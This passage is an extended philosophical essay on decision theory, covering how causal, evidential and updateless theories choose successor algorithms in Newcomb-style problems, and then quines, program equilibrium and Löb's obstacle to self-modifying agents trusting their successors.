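Maximin can be made stricter and still pass. Pettigrew adds a clause that forbids an option if some alternative is at least as good in every state and better in one. Another theory could rule out this stricter version only by doing at least as well in every problem and state and better somewhere. In the problem where it did better, it would have to pick an option that was at least as good in every state, and better in one, than the option stricter maximin picked. But the added clause already forbids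 picking an option that has such an alternative, so no theory can do this. The same reasoning covers maximax, which chooses the option with the best possible outcome, and rules that mix the best and worst outcomes in fixed proportions.

In the bet with an unknown price, someone who follows maximin never buys, because any purchase might lose money. Any policy that sometimes buys has a worse worst case, so never buying is strictly better by maximin's own standard. This holds even for someone who is 99 per cent sure of the event, who gives up an expected gain of about 0.49 by not buying.

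The proof for expected utility theory also works for the opposite rule, which always selects the option with the lowest expected utility. No theory can get a lower expected utility in any problem, so none can get a lower average across problems, and the rule is therefore the best theory to use by its own standard. With p = 0.3, someone following it buys the ticket only when the price is above 0.3 and expects to lose 0.245. The rule isn't vague or permissive, and it recommends itself for every P and every μ, just as expected utility theory does. Rejecting it requires the premise that people should aim for more of what they value, which the test doesn't supply.

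Passing is therefore at most a necessary condition, which is all that Pettigrew claims. The condition excludes some theories that intelligent people have defended at length, and it gives their defenders a reason for doubt that doesn't depend on intuitions about the Allais lotteries. It still relies on the judgement that a correct theory must permit its own use. This judgement is about a general principle rather than a particular case, and it is quite plausible when using the theory has no side effects.

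Choosing μ takes further judgement, just as choosing the weights in a performance score does. Pettigrew's uniform distribution makes the calculations manageable, but nobody has shown that it resembles the choices people really face, and a farmer and a stockbroker will expect very different ones. Expected utility theory recommends itself for every μ, so this judgement matters only for the case against its rivals. Risk-weighted utility, for example, also recommends itself if a person is certain which problem they will face.

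One could avoid choosing μ by requiring a correct theory to recommend itself whatever problems a person expects. A single distribution under which a theory fails to do so, such as the one with the two shares, would then refute it. People often defend sure-loss arguments in the same way, saying that a possible series of losing bets reveals an inconsistency even if no bookmaker ever offers it. Pettigrew rejected that defence in a 2020 book on those arguments and asked instead how people would do across the decisions they might plausibly face. By that standard, whether risk-weighted utility fails depends on which expectations are plausible.

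## Why some theories choose a different successor

Pettigrew's theorem assumes that choosing a theory affects only which options the person later picks. That assumption fails whenever somebody else acts on a guess about how the person makes decisions. For example, lenders try to predict who will repay them, and blackmailers look for victims who will pay. People can then gain or lose from following a theory before they use it to make a choice.

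The proof uses the same probabilities P(s) for every theory. If other agents respond to theory T, and T(D) is again the option it selects from problem D, the value of installing it is instead

Σ P(s | install T) × U(T(D), s).

A theory can select the best option in every state and still do worse than a theory that doesn't, because installing it makes the good states less likely. In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxing program gets 1,000 dollars more than a one-boxing program in each state, but a predictor who has read it will almost always leave the opaque box empty.

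### The successor that a CDT agent builds

Suppose an agent following CDT can rewrite its program only at seven in the morning. A predictor will scan the program at noon, and the agent will face Newcomb's problem in the evening. By CDT's standard, a one-boxing successor (the algorithm that will make the agent's later decisions) is worth $990,000 and a two-boxing successor is worth $11,000. The agent installs the one-boxer, for the same reason as the engineer who was convinced of CDT.

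If the predictor scanned the program at six, nothing the agent does at seven can affect the forecast. The usual argument for taking both boxes then applies to the choice of successor, so the agent goes on two-boxing, even if the predictor could tell from the program exactly what the agent would do at seven.

An agent that expects to meet both predictors will want a successor that can tell them apart. Suppose the agent will play one game with each this evening, and both predict its choices with 99 per cent accuracy. Let p be the probability that the six o'clock predictor has filled its opaque box.

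| Successor | Value by CDT's standard at seven | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, unchanged | 1,000,000p + 12,000 | 22,000 |
| One-boxes in both games | 1,000,000p + 990,000 | 1,980,000 |
| One-boxes only with the noon predictor | 1,000,000p + 991,000 | 1,001,000 |

The agent installs the program that one-boxes only with the noon predictor because, whatever the value of p, that program is worth 1,000 dollars more than one-boxing in both games. Yet agents that one-box in both games leave with almost twice as much money.

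People usually call this program "son of CDT". Arbital's *Son of CDT* remarks that the moment when the parent wrote the code has an almost magical significance for the program. The clock time is a stand-in for whether the prediction causally depends on the rewriting. A predictor who works next year from a copy of the code made at six still counts as early, and the rewriting can't affect a prediction based on the agent's age and school grades.

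*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a case where this costs the agent 100 million dollars. A researcher has the agent's original source code and could release a virus that would cost each of them 150 million dollars unless the agent pays 100 million to have it switched off. The researcher will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. The agent can rewrite itself after the researcher gets the code but before the researcher decides. Under CDT, rewriting itself to refuse payment would not change a forecast based on the old code, so the agent stays willing to pay. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus, and the agent pays.

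The son of CDT probably has no reason to change again. If it is later offered a choice of algorithms, it can pick the one CDT would have chosen at seven o'clock, which is the one it already runs. So CDT doesn't choose itself as its successor, but the son of CDT may keep choosing itself indefinitely, always treating early and late predictors differently. Critics find it hard to believe that rational choice depends on when an agent happened to gain access to its own code.

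### Evidence that an EDT agent would pay to avoid

An agent following EDT already takes one box in the ordinary game, so it has no reason to rewrite itself for either predictor. It runs into difficulty when it will learn something between the prediction and the choice. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) discusses a case called Optional Newcomb, in which the experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box before the agent chooses, unless the agent pays them 1 dollar not to. The predictor has reliably forecast both whether the agent will pay and how many boxes it will take.

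Once the agent has seen inside the opaque box, its choice gives it no further evidence about the contents. Taking both boxes is then worth 1,000 dollars more than taking one, so an agent following EDT will take both, and it can foresee that it will. If the predictor is 99 per cent accurate, the agent therefore expects 11,000 dollars if it doesn't pay. If it pays, it won't know the contents when it chooses and will take one box, which is worth 990,000 dollars minus the fee. It therefore pays the one-dollar fee, and it would pay anything up to 979,000 dollars to avoid free information.

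This doesn't contradict Good's theorem that free evidence never hurts, because here the decision to look is evidence about what is in the box. Isaacs and Levinstein point out that the agent would rather commit its later self to taking one box and keep its dollar. So EDT doesn't always choose EDT as its successor either.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, examines what happens if agents can bind themselves to plans. He models binding as a set of extra options, each of which takes the agent directly to wherever some plan would have led. An EDT agent with these options does well in Optional Newcomb and in a betting case from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius that is meant to favour CDT.

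In that case, the Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins 1 dollar or loses 2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins 2 or loses 1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet. An EDT agent prefers the Red Sox bet whichever answer it hears, because that bet pays more if won and loses less if lost. It can expect to lose 7 dollars over the ten games, while a CDT agent ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees and can expect to win 7. But an EDT agent that can bind itself will commit to the Yankees before hearing any prediction, and do as well as the CDT agent.

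Binding is less useful to a CDT agent than to an EDT agent. If the predictor made the forecast before the CDT agent was born, the agent never had a chance to influence it and will always take both boxes. An EDT agent can wait to bind itself until just before it sees the evidence. It has no chance to do so if it came into existence already knowing what the boxes contain, though Meacham replies that such an agent never expected one-boxing to make it rich.

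Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne concluded that a theory isn't at fault if the only people who lose out by following it are those who can't commit themselves in advance. Meacham disagrees, because giving someone the power to commit changes the decision problem, so this defence amounts to saying that the agent would have been fine in a different situation. He accepts the weaker principle that we shouldn't blame a theory for a loss that no theory could have avoided, but some theories do avoid these losses.

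### Choosing the whole policy in advance

One of them is the theory that Dai proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which people later named updateless decision theory (UDT). A policy π says what the agent will do after each thing it might observe. UDT selects the policy with the highest value of

Σ P(w) × U(w, π),

where the sum is over possible worlds w, P is the agent's prior, and U(w, π) is the utility of w if the agent follows π. When the agent observes x, it does π(x). It doesn't go back and recalculate the sum with probabilities updated on x.

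UDT still uses evidence. The farmer's policy of harvesting if the barometer falls and waiting otherwise is worth about 79.4, more than any policy that ignores the barometer, so a farmer following UDT acts like one who updates by Bayes's rule. UDT and Bayesian updating lead to different actions only if what the agent does after one observation affects what happens in worlds where it observes something else.

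This removes the motive for binding. Suppose a UDT agent can install any successor at any time. A successor's value to the agent depends on the policy it will carry out. The agent still uses its original prior and utility function, so it ranks policies exactly as it did at the start. It already follows the policy it ranks highest, so no successor can look better to it. In Optional Newcomb, it keeps its dollar, looks in the box, and takes only the opaque one whatever it sees. It also takes one box with both the six o'clock and the noon predictor, since both forecasts depend on what its algorithm does.

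The argument assumes that calculation uses no time or other resources and that others respond only to the agent's policy. A demon who punishes agents for following UDT, whatever their policy, would still give a UDT agent a reason to switch to another theory.

Meacham independently described a closely related theory, cohesive decision theory, on which people should do whatever they would initially have wanted to commit themselves to doing. A comment under Dai's post proposes a similar rule for machines, that a machine should give whatever answer its creator would have written for that input in a complete table of answers, given unlimited time. But the machine then inherits its creator's way of judging tables. A creator who follows CDT would write a table that treats early and late predictors differently.

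The best-known objection to UDT is a case called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for 100 dollars. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the agent will never meet the predictor again.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss |
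|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | 10,000 | −100 | 4,950 |
| Refuse on tails | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent following UDT pays. The table treats the predictor as perfect, but the agent would pay at any accuracy above 50.5 per cent. Agents following CDT or EDT refuse because they now know that they will get nothing for their money, although before the toss either would have bound itself to pay. *Towards a New Decision Theory* represents the case, with heads and tails reversed, as a short program with two branches. One branch runs the agent's algorithm to find out whether it pays, and in the other a predictor works out what the same algorithm would have done. The agent's answer therefore affects both branches, and UDT takes both into account.

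A UDT agent that pays the mugger is like a householder who pays an insurance premium in a year when the house doesn't burn down. But the householder agreed to the policy beforehand, while the agent pays even if it had never thought about muggings before this one.

In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Elias Schmied adapts a case with much higher stakes from the philosopher Will MacAskill. The last person in the universe has to take one of two boxes. Taking the right-hand box will cover the room in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. The left-hand box contains a bomb if a predictor, now long dead, forecast that the person would take the right-hand box on seeing a bomb in the left. Otherwise it is empty. The person can see a bomb in the left-hand box. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion times.

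Judged from the prior, a policy of going left almost certainly avoids the cleaning, so UDT recommends it unless burning to death is about a trillion trillion times worse than a few hours of cleaning. Someone with fairly ordinary values is therefore supposed to take a box they can see will kill them. Defenders reply that, by the case's own description, this happens only once in a trillion trillion times, and that a policy should not be judged by so rare a failure. This is a fair defence of having the policy, but it is harder to accept as advice to someone looking at the bomb.

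UDT also depends heavily on the prior. In the mugging, an agent pays only if its prior for heads is above about 1 per cent. Two agents who have since learned the same things, including that the coin landed tails, may act differently because they started with different priors. It is also unclear which prior UDT should use. Meacham considers the agent's first actual beliefs, but finds that choice arbitrary and prefers the beliefs the agent ought to have with no evidence. People disagree about what those beliefs are, as Dai's objection to the Solomonoff prior showed.

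### Does a theory that replaces itself refute itself?

Critics of CDT use its choice of successor as an argument against the theory itself. A careful version has these premises:

- R1. In some situations, CDT requires an agent to replace CDT with another algorithm.
- R2. This can happen to an agent that reasons without effort or error, doesn't expect its values to change and always does what its algorithm selects.
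- R3. It can happen even if other agents respond only to what the algorithm will choose, and not to how it reasons.
- R4. A theory that requires its own replacement under those conditions isn't the correct theory of rational choice.

The noon predictor establishes R1. R2 is needed because some reasons for replacing an algorithm don't reflect badly on it. Meacham gives the example of an alcoholic who should stay away from a bar, although going and not drinking would be better. She can't trust herself to follow a rule, but that is no objection to the rule. R3 excludes demons who punish people for their beliefs about rationality. A similar argument applies to EDT if the agent will see into the boxes before it chooses.

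The dispute is about R4. The case for it is that the agent wants the same thing at seven in the morning as in the evening, and already knows everything relevant about what will happen. In the morning, it considers taking both boxes that evening a costly mistake and rewrites itself to prevent it. If it doesn't get the chance, CDT will recommend taking both boxes in the evening as the only rational choice. CDT's critics think a theory meant to bring about good results should be able to recommend the same choice at both times.

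CDT's defenders accept R1 and reject R4. They say it can be rational to make oneself irrational, so the best disposition to have may not be one that leads to rational acts. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), David Lewis explained that two-boxers never had a million to take, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He was following Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who had said that a good predictor who rewards predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich. In 1999 James Joyce imagined a two-boxer who admits she would like to be the kind of person the predictor favours, but who can consistently add that, since she isn't, it would be silly not to take the 1,000 dollars.

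Meacham finds this unsatisfying as a reply to the one-boxers' argument from wealth. The reply shows that CDT is consistent, but supporters of EDT will answer that an act is rational if the predictor reliably rewards it in advance. Defenders of CDT need a further reason to assess the disposition and the act separately.

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz accepts that anyone who can bind themselves before the prediction should bind themselves to taking one box. But in his view, binding turns the later self into an automaton that carries out a plan without looking at its options. An ideally rational agent may therefore end up taking one box, though nobody can rationally decide to do so once the predictor has filled the boxes.

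*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* extends this to a case by Arif Ahmed in which the agent chooses twice. The transparent box is now empty, and the opaque box holds 100 dollars if the predictor forecast one-boxing. After taking one box or both, the agent must bet on whether the forecast was right. A bet that it was right wins 25 dollars or loses 75, and a bet that it was wrong wins 75 or loses 25.

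| Plan | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | 125 | −75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | 75 | 75 |
| Two boxes, bet "right" | 25 | 25 |
| Two boxes, bet "wrong" | 175 | −25 |

Whatever the forecast was, each plan that bets "right" pays 50 dollars less than the plan that reverses both choices. An agent choosing a whole plan by CDT would therefore bet "wrong". But once it has taken its boxes, it is almost sure that the forecast was right, so it bets "right", although it has learned nothing unexpected. Schwarz doesn't think this is a fault, because at each step the agent controls only its present choice and should treat its later choices like another person's. Like either of the arrested clones, it can't bring about the better combination alone.

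This explains well how a rational act can depart from the best plan, but it has the drawback of treating a person's plans for this evening much like attempts to manage a colleague.

### Parfit on theories that tell us not to follow them

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit gave the most general defence of separating the disposition from the act. He calls a theory self-effacing if it requires people to make themselves believe some other theory. His main example is the self-interest theory, on which it is rational for each person to do what will be best for themselves. He argues that this theory might be self-effacing and still be true.

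He borrows a case from Thomas Schelling. An armed robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens the safe where he keeps his gold. The police will arrive in fifteen minutes, but the man believes that the robber will probably kill the whole family even if he gets the gold. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short while. Since threats no longer influence him, the robber has nothing to gain from making them. It was rational for the man to take the drug, even though what he says and does under its influence is irrational.

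Parfit also imagines that Satan rules the universe. Satan can't change which theory of rationality is best, but he finds out which one it is and makes sure that believing it has terrible effects by that theory's own standard. According to the best theory, everyone should then stop believing it. It would be odd to conclude that this made the theory false, since Satan picked it because it was the best.

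This seems to decisively refute the simple claim that a correct theory can never require its own replacement. But it doesn't refute R4, because Satan responds to what people believe and so violates R3. No change in the choices the best theory recommends would satisfy him. With Newcomb's predictor, by contrast, a theory would only have to recommend one box for its followers to get the million.

Parfit's dispute with David Gauthier is more relevant. Gauthier held, roughly, that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), Parfit tries again to refute him. Suppose a man on a desert island always carries out his threats, and has been forcing his neighbour to work for him by threatening to blow them both up. The neighbour makes himself disposed to ignore threats and lets this be known. This is sensible,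 because it normally makes threatening him pointless. But one day the other man forgets about the neighbour's disposition and threatens to set off the bomb unless he gets some coconuts. Gauthier's principle implies that it would be rational for the neighbour to refuse and die, but Parfit thinks he clearly should hand over the coconuts.

In Parfit's example, the bomber responds only to how his neighbour will act, so the case is a fair test of R4. It has the same structure as the box with the bomb in it, and a supporter of UDT will again answer that refusing is part of a policy that was worth having. The example makes that answer look unattractive but does not show that it is inconsistent.

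### How far the two sides still disagree

The best disposition may also be harder to identify than one-boxers suppose. Schwarz describes a game called Newcomb's Revenge, in which the predictor fills the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge game, but original two-boxers usually get 1,001,000 dollars and original one-boxers 1,000. If both predictors are 99 per cent accurate, a one-boxing disposition earns more on average only if the probability of facing the original game rather than the Revenge game is above about 50.03 per cent.

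A reader replied that people reward trustworthiness every day, whereas demons who reward the opposite are rare. That is a good reason for a person to be trustworthy. Schwarz answered that real people also care about others, their own integrity and their reputation, so they may already have reason to cooperate under CDT. Either way, the value of a trustworthy disposition depends on which kinds of predictor the agent will meet.

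*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) argues that CDT needs less repair than its critics think. Neal says that realistic predictors would rely on statistical patterns that are far from perfect but accurate enough for CDT and EDT to recommend different choices, and that taking both boxes looks right when people consider such predictors in concrete detail. He thinks a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts, and the simulated participant might be conscious and unable to tell that it wasn't the real one. Anyone facing the boxes would then have to allow that they might be the simulation, whose choice causes the predictor to fill the box, so CDT would recommend taking only one.

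If this is right, a CDT agent that meets a simulating predictor can take one box without rewriting itself, even if the predictor copied its mind years ago. The unattractive difference between early and late predictors disappears in that case. But the argument works best for human beings. Someone with a short program's source code might prove, without simulating anything that could wonder whether it was real, that the program will take both boxes. Neal mostly sets aside artificial participants, the ones for whom choosing a successor is a practical matter.

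Schmied proposes to settle the dispute by splitting the subject into decision theory, which would cover which choices are rational, and "commitment theory", which would cover how people should make their future selves irrational. Everyone could then resolve now to act as they would have wanted to commit themselves to act, which in practice would mean following something like UDT. He thinks the difference between early and late predictors hardly matters for humans, because nobody has been predicting people's earlier selves in enough detail. It could matter more for a program if other people have kept old copies of it.

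Schmied doesn't think this framing is ultimately correct, and Dai objected to it in the comments. Dai didn't want to concede that people should force their future selves to be irrational before anyone had ruled out the simpler account that they should do what is rational at all times.

Two attractive principles conflict in counterfactual mugging. The first is that nobody should choose an option they know to be worse for them than another they could choose instead. The second is that an ideal agent shouldn't want to replace its own algorithm when others care only about its choices. An agent that follows the first principle will refuse to pay once the coin has landed tails. But if it judged policies by expected utility before the toss, it would have wanted a successor that pays, which violates the second principle. CDT keeps the first principle and UDT keeps the second, but no theory that judges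 policies this way can keep both.

An engineer choosing a program before anyone has scanned it can often ignore this conflict, because followers of CDT and UDT both want a program that takes one box and pays the mugger. Somebody who wants to know which theory is true has to decide which principle matters more. Schwarz, who would pay the blackmailer, admits in *On Functional Decision Theory* that neither he nor his opponents can prove their judgement from neutral premises.

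## Programs that reproduce themselves and agents that trust their successors

An agent that compares possible successors with its present algorithm needs a way to refer to that algorithm. It can't do this by storing a complete copy of its code inside the code, because the copy would need another copy inside it, and so on forever. Programmers avoid this problem with a technique called quining, and Yudkowsky borrowed the word when he suggested that a quining algorithm might have "hit bottom".

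People use the word for a program's ability to print its own source code, to recognise an exact copy of itself in somebody else's code, or to compare itself with other programs and choose itself. Yudkowsky's suggestion needs the last of these, which is much harder to achieve than the other two.

### A program that prints itself

This is a complete program in the language Python:

```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
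```

The part in quotation marks is a template. In it, %r marks a gap, and %% becomes a single % in the finished text. The last instruction fills the gap with the template itself, including the quotation marks, and prints the result, which matches the line above character for character. The same trick works in English if the instruction "Print the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks" is followed by the same sentence in quotation marks. Anyone who follows the instruction will reproduce the whole text.

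The program avoids an endless series of copies by using one piece of text both as the pattern to print and as the material to insert in it. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) traces the underlying idea to John von Neumann, who observed that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read.

The logician Stephen Kleene had proved something more general in 1938. Number all the programs, and write φₙ(y) for the output of program n on input y. One form of Kleene's recursion theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* sets out, is that for every computable function f(x, y) there is a number n such that

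φₙ(y) = f(n, y) for every y,

where both sides may be undefined if the computation never finishes. A programmer can therefore write a program as if its own number were an extra input, x, and some program will behave in exactly that way without anyone giving it the number. If f(x, y) = x, the result is a program that prints itself. If f(x, y) = x + y, the result is a program that adds its own number to whatever it receives.

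Another form of Kleene's theorem concerns procedures that rewrite programs. Let f be any computable procedure that always finishes and turns one program number into another. Then there is a program n that behaves exactly like program f(n). To prove this, let b(x) be the number of a program that runs program x on the input x, treats the answer as a program number, and runs that program. We can compute b(x) from x even if program x never finishes. Let program k compute f(b(x)) from x, and let n = b(k). Program n runs k on k, which gives f(b(k)), or f(n), and then runs program f(n), so n and f(n) behave the same way. Running k on its own number corresponds to filling the template with itself in the Python program.

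This is a reason to be cautious about the phrase "hit bottom". For any computable procedure meant to improve decision algorithms, however bad, the theorem guarantees that there is an algorithm whose behaviour the procedure doesn't change. For example, a procedure might rewrite every program so that it takes whichever of two options the original would have refused. A program whose behaviour is unchanged by that rewriting can never pick an option, since it would also have to pick the other one, so the fixed point is a program that runs for ever without choosing.

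Decision theorists still need the theorem because the formula for UDT refers to the agent's own policy, which looks circular. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) note in *Understanding Trust* that quines resolve the circularity.

### Adding one line to any rule

Take any decision algorithm R, such as one that tells the farmer to harvest today whatever the weather. Let Q be the problem of choosing among all decision algorithms, and define

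f(x, y) = x if y = Q, and R(y) otherwise.

By the recursion theorem, there is a program that outputs its own source code when it faces Q and follows R in every other problem. In practice, the programmer adds one line to R. The same line works for a program that maximises expected utility, for Harris's norm of always choosing the worst, and for a program that picks options in alphabetical order. The output of these programs on Q is unrelated to how well they choose in other problems, so self-reproduction alone does not justify using any of them.

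The extra line is arguably a cheat, because it bypasses R. A CDT agent that expected a predictor to scan its program at noon would prefer a one-boxing successor, but with the extra line it would still output itself. So we could require an algorithm to handle Q by the same method it uses for everything else.

That is a sensible requirement, but nobody can check it by looking at the output, since a program that compared every alternative and then chose itself would print the same text. The requirement also lets in some terrible algorithms. For example, the rule of minimising expected utility recommends itself by its ordinary method, without an extra line, as the proof in the section on self-recommending theories showed.

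### Cooperating only with exact copies

A program that has its own source code can also compare it with another program's. The standard use of this is in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which the two arrested clones faced. In Tennenholtz's version, two programmers share a computer, and each one's program must allow or refuse public use of a private resource, such as disk space. Suppose each programmer gets 2 if both programs allow it (cooperate) and 1 if both refuse (defect). If only one defects, its programmer gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns a programmer 1 more whatever the other program does, so in the ordinary game both defect.

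Now suppose each program can read the other's text before it acts. Tennenholtz considers a program that cooperates if the two texts are identical and otherwise defects. If both programmers submit it, both programs cooperate and each programmer gets 2. If one programmer submits a different program, the texts no longer match, the remaining copy defects, and the programmer who switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching alone, so submitting this program is a Nash equilibrium for both, even without a second round in which to punish a defector.

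The idea is older than Tennenholtz's paper. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues credit it to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. They call the program CliqueBot because it cooperates only with its own clique.

Being in equilibrium with its copies does little to recommend a program, though, since two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. Tennenholtz proved that programs like his can sustain any outcome the players could reach by acting independently, provided that each player gets at least the payoff the others can't prevent. In this game that minimum is 1, so both programmers could submit a text under which player one always cooperates and player two cooperates half the time. Player one then expects 1 and player two expects 2.5, and neither would gain by submitting something else. Comparing texts enforces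 whatever bargain the text contains, as in the scheme for dividing winnings that started the 2009 exchange, but the programmers have to find the bargain another way.

The method also breaks easily. If one programmer indents with a tab and the other with spaces, the texts differ, so both programs defect and each programmer gets 1 instead of 2. Howard wrote his version in BASIC and McAfee wrote his in the notation of recursion theory, so the two programs would have defected against each other even though they use the same idea.

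Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call these equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that run their opponents instead of comparing texts. Such programs respond in the same way to any two opponents that act alike. But if two programs each start by running the other, neither finishes. One fix is for a program to cooperate immediately with a probability of, say, 5 per cent, and otherwise to simulate its opponent's play against it and copy the simulated move. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after 20 levels on average, the last program cooperates, and all the others copy it. A program that always defects would get an average of only 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.1 against this one, so cooperating is still better.

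An agent that approved only exact copies of itself as successors would have the same weakness as CliqueBot. It would reject a version of itself with a typo fixed in a comment or with a faster sorting algorithm. To approve a successor that differs from it, the agent has to reason about what the successor will do.

### Löb's theorem

LaVictoire and colleagues describe a program, FairBot, that reasons about its opponent in this way. It searches for a proof from the standard axioms of arithmetic that the opponent will cooperate with it, and it cooperates if and only if such a proof exists. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although it seems equally coherent for both to defect. Their cooperation follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

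Let T be a theory that includes arithmetic, and let P be any sentence in its language. Löb's theorem is that if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P. For the FairBots, let P be "both programs cooperate". Their code guarantees that if T proves P, then P is true, and T can prove this from the code. So by Löb's theorem T proves P, both programs find the proof, and both cooperate.

The theorem is surprising because "if T proves P, then P" sounds like something one could safely assume about any P. The proof relies on the same kind of self-reference as a quine:

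1. There is a sentence L that T can show to be equivalent to "if T proves L, then P".
2. Suppose T proves L. Then T also proves "if T proves L, then P". T can check finished proofs, so it proves that it proves L. Putting these together, T proves P.
3. T can carry out the reasoning in step 2 itself, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves P".
4. By assumption, T proves "if T proves P, then P". Combined with step 3, this means that T proves "if T proves L, then P".
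5. That sentence is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
6. By step 2, T therefore proves P.

FairBot will cooperate with a copy of itself in another programming language, because its proof concerns what the other program does, not how it is written. Its drawback is that it also cooperates with programs that cooperate with everybody, when it could get 3 by defecting. LaVictoire and colleagues prefer PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. For that second proof, it uses a slightly stronger theory, arithmetic plus the assumption that arithmetic is consistent.

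| Program | Against an exact copy | Against a reworded copy | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as the other two in every column. Some people may think it unfair to exploit a program that trusts everyone. LaVictoire and colleagues answer with the case of somebody with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and put them in hospital, but it almost certainly won't, so the patient and the virus are formally in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates. Nobody thinks the patient should therefore cooperate too, by going out and infecting their friends. I find this convincing about viruses, but whether it applies to a trusting person is a moral question that has to be answered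 before anyone can read the table as a ranking.

### What an agent has to prove about its successor

Löb's theorem helps two FairBots cooperate, but it makes it hard for an agent to trust its own reasoning. Suppose a theory of arithmetic T could prove "if T proves P, then P" for every sentence P. By the theorem, T would then prove every sentence, including 0 = 1. So if T is consistent, it can't prove that whatever it proves is true. It can prove "if T proves P, then P" only for the sentences P that it already proves.

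Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff explained why this matters for self-modifying agents in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent tiles if it is willing to build successors that share its important properties and build successors of their own, like a pattern of tiles repeating across a floor. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, if all the agents share the same axioms, trusting a later one means proving that its conclusions will be true.

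Imagine a machine that controls the sluice gates on a farm and may open a gate only if it has proved in T that the neighbour's field will stay dry. It could hand over to a faster controller that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. To approve the change, it would reason as follows:

- The new controller will open a gate only if it has a proof in T that the field will stay dry.
- Whatever T proves is true.
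- Therefore, whichever gates the new controller opens, the field will stay dry.

The machine can establish the first premise by reading the new controller's code, but Löb's theorem prevents it from proving the second. It could instead work out and check every decision the new controller will ever make, but then it would have to do all of the new controller's computation itself, and there would be no point in building a faster controller. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore ask for a way to trust a successor without predicting its particular choices, a requirement that Demski and colleagues call the Vingean Principle.

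*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) observes that an agent in this position can't affirm the soundness of the reasoning it used before the modification. The machine faces this problem even if it leaves its code alone, because tomorrow's controller is still a successor that will act on proofs in T.

A theory can prove that a weaker theory is sound, so the machine could approve a successor that reasons less powerfully than it does. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, and define T₂ and T₃ in the same way. A machine that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. Each successor can prove less than its predecessor, whereas somebody building a self-improving machine would want it to prove more. After three handovers,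 the machine uses only ordinary arithmetic and can approve only successors that use something weaker still.

Similar trouble arises when an agent tries to predict its own choice. Suppose an agent picks whichever option it can prove to be better, and it can prove that cooperating would earn 5 and defecting would earn 2. An outside observer who trusts the agent's theory can see that it will cooperate. The agent can't prove this, because it can't rule out that its theory is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory could also prove that defecting would earn 42, and then the agent might defect. An algorithm that compares itself with its rivals has to predict its own future choices, so it needs to assume that its theory is consistent, which it can't prove.

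The problem extends beyond agents that do mathematics. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can form sentences about their own reasoning. Many models in game theory, computer science and philosophy rely on these logics. For example, one common assumption is that a rational agent never believes a contradiction and believes this about itself, but Löb's theorem implies that such an agent does believe a contradiction. The paper offers two weaker logics that avoid the problem.

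The new sluice controller may still be safe. If T is sound, the controller will keep the field dry, and the people on the farm may have excellent reasons to think that T is sound, such as that the axioms of arithmetic seem obviously true and have never led anyone into trouble. But the machine can't derive that confidence from the axioms. So an algorithm that acts only on proofs from its own theory can't choose itself on the grounds that its reasoning is sound.

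### Escapes, and what they cost

The easiest way around the problem is for the programmers to let the machine build any successor that uses T and obeys the same rule, without requiring it to prove that T is sound. A commenter on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI paper* (So8res, 2013) suggests something like this and asks whether it would matter that the agents could then never improve their logic. It might matter a great deal if the original theory is too weak for some important problem. This solution is also a more defensible version of the extra line. The machine approves successors like itself because its programmers decided that it should, so its approval is only as reliable as their judgement of T.

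One could also let the successor think but not act. The original machine could then consider its suggestions and keep control of the gates. In a self-modifying program, this could mean protecting some parts of the source code from rewriting, as *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* notes, but those parts would then never improve.

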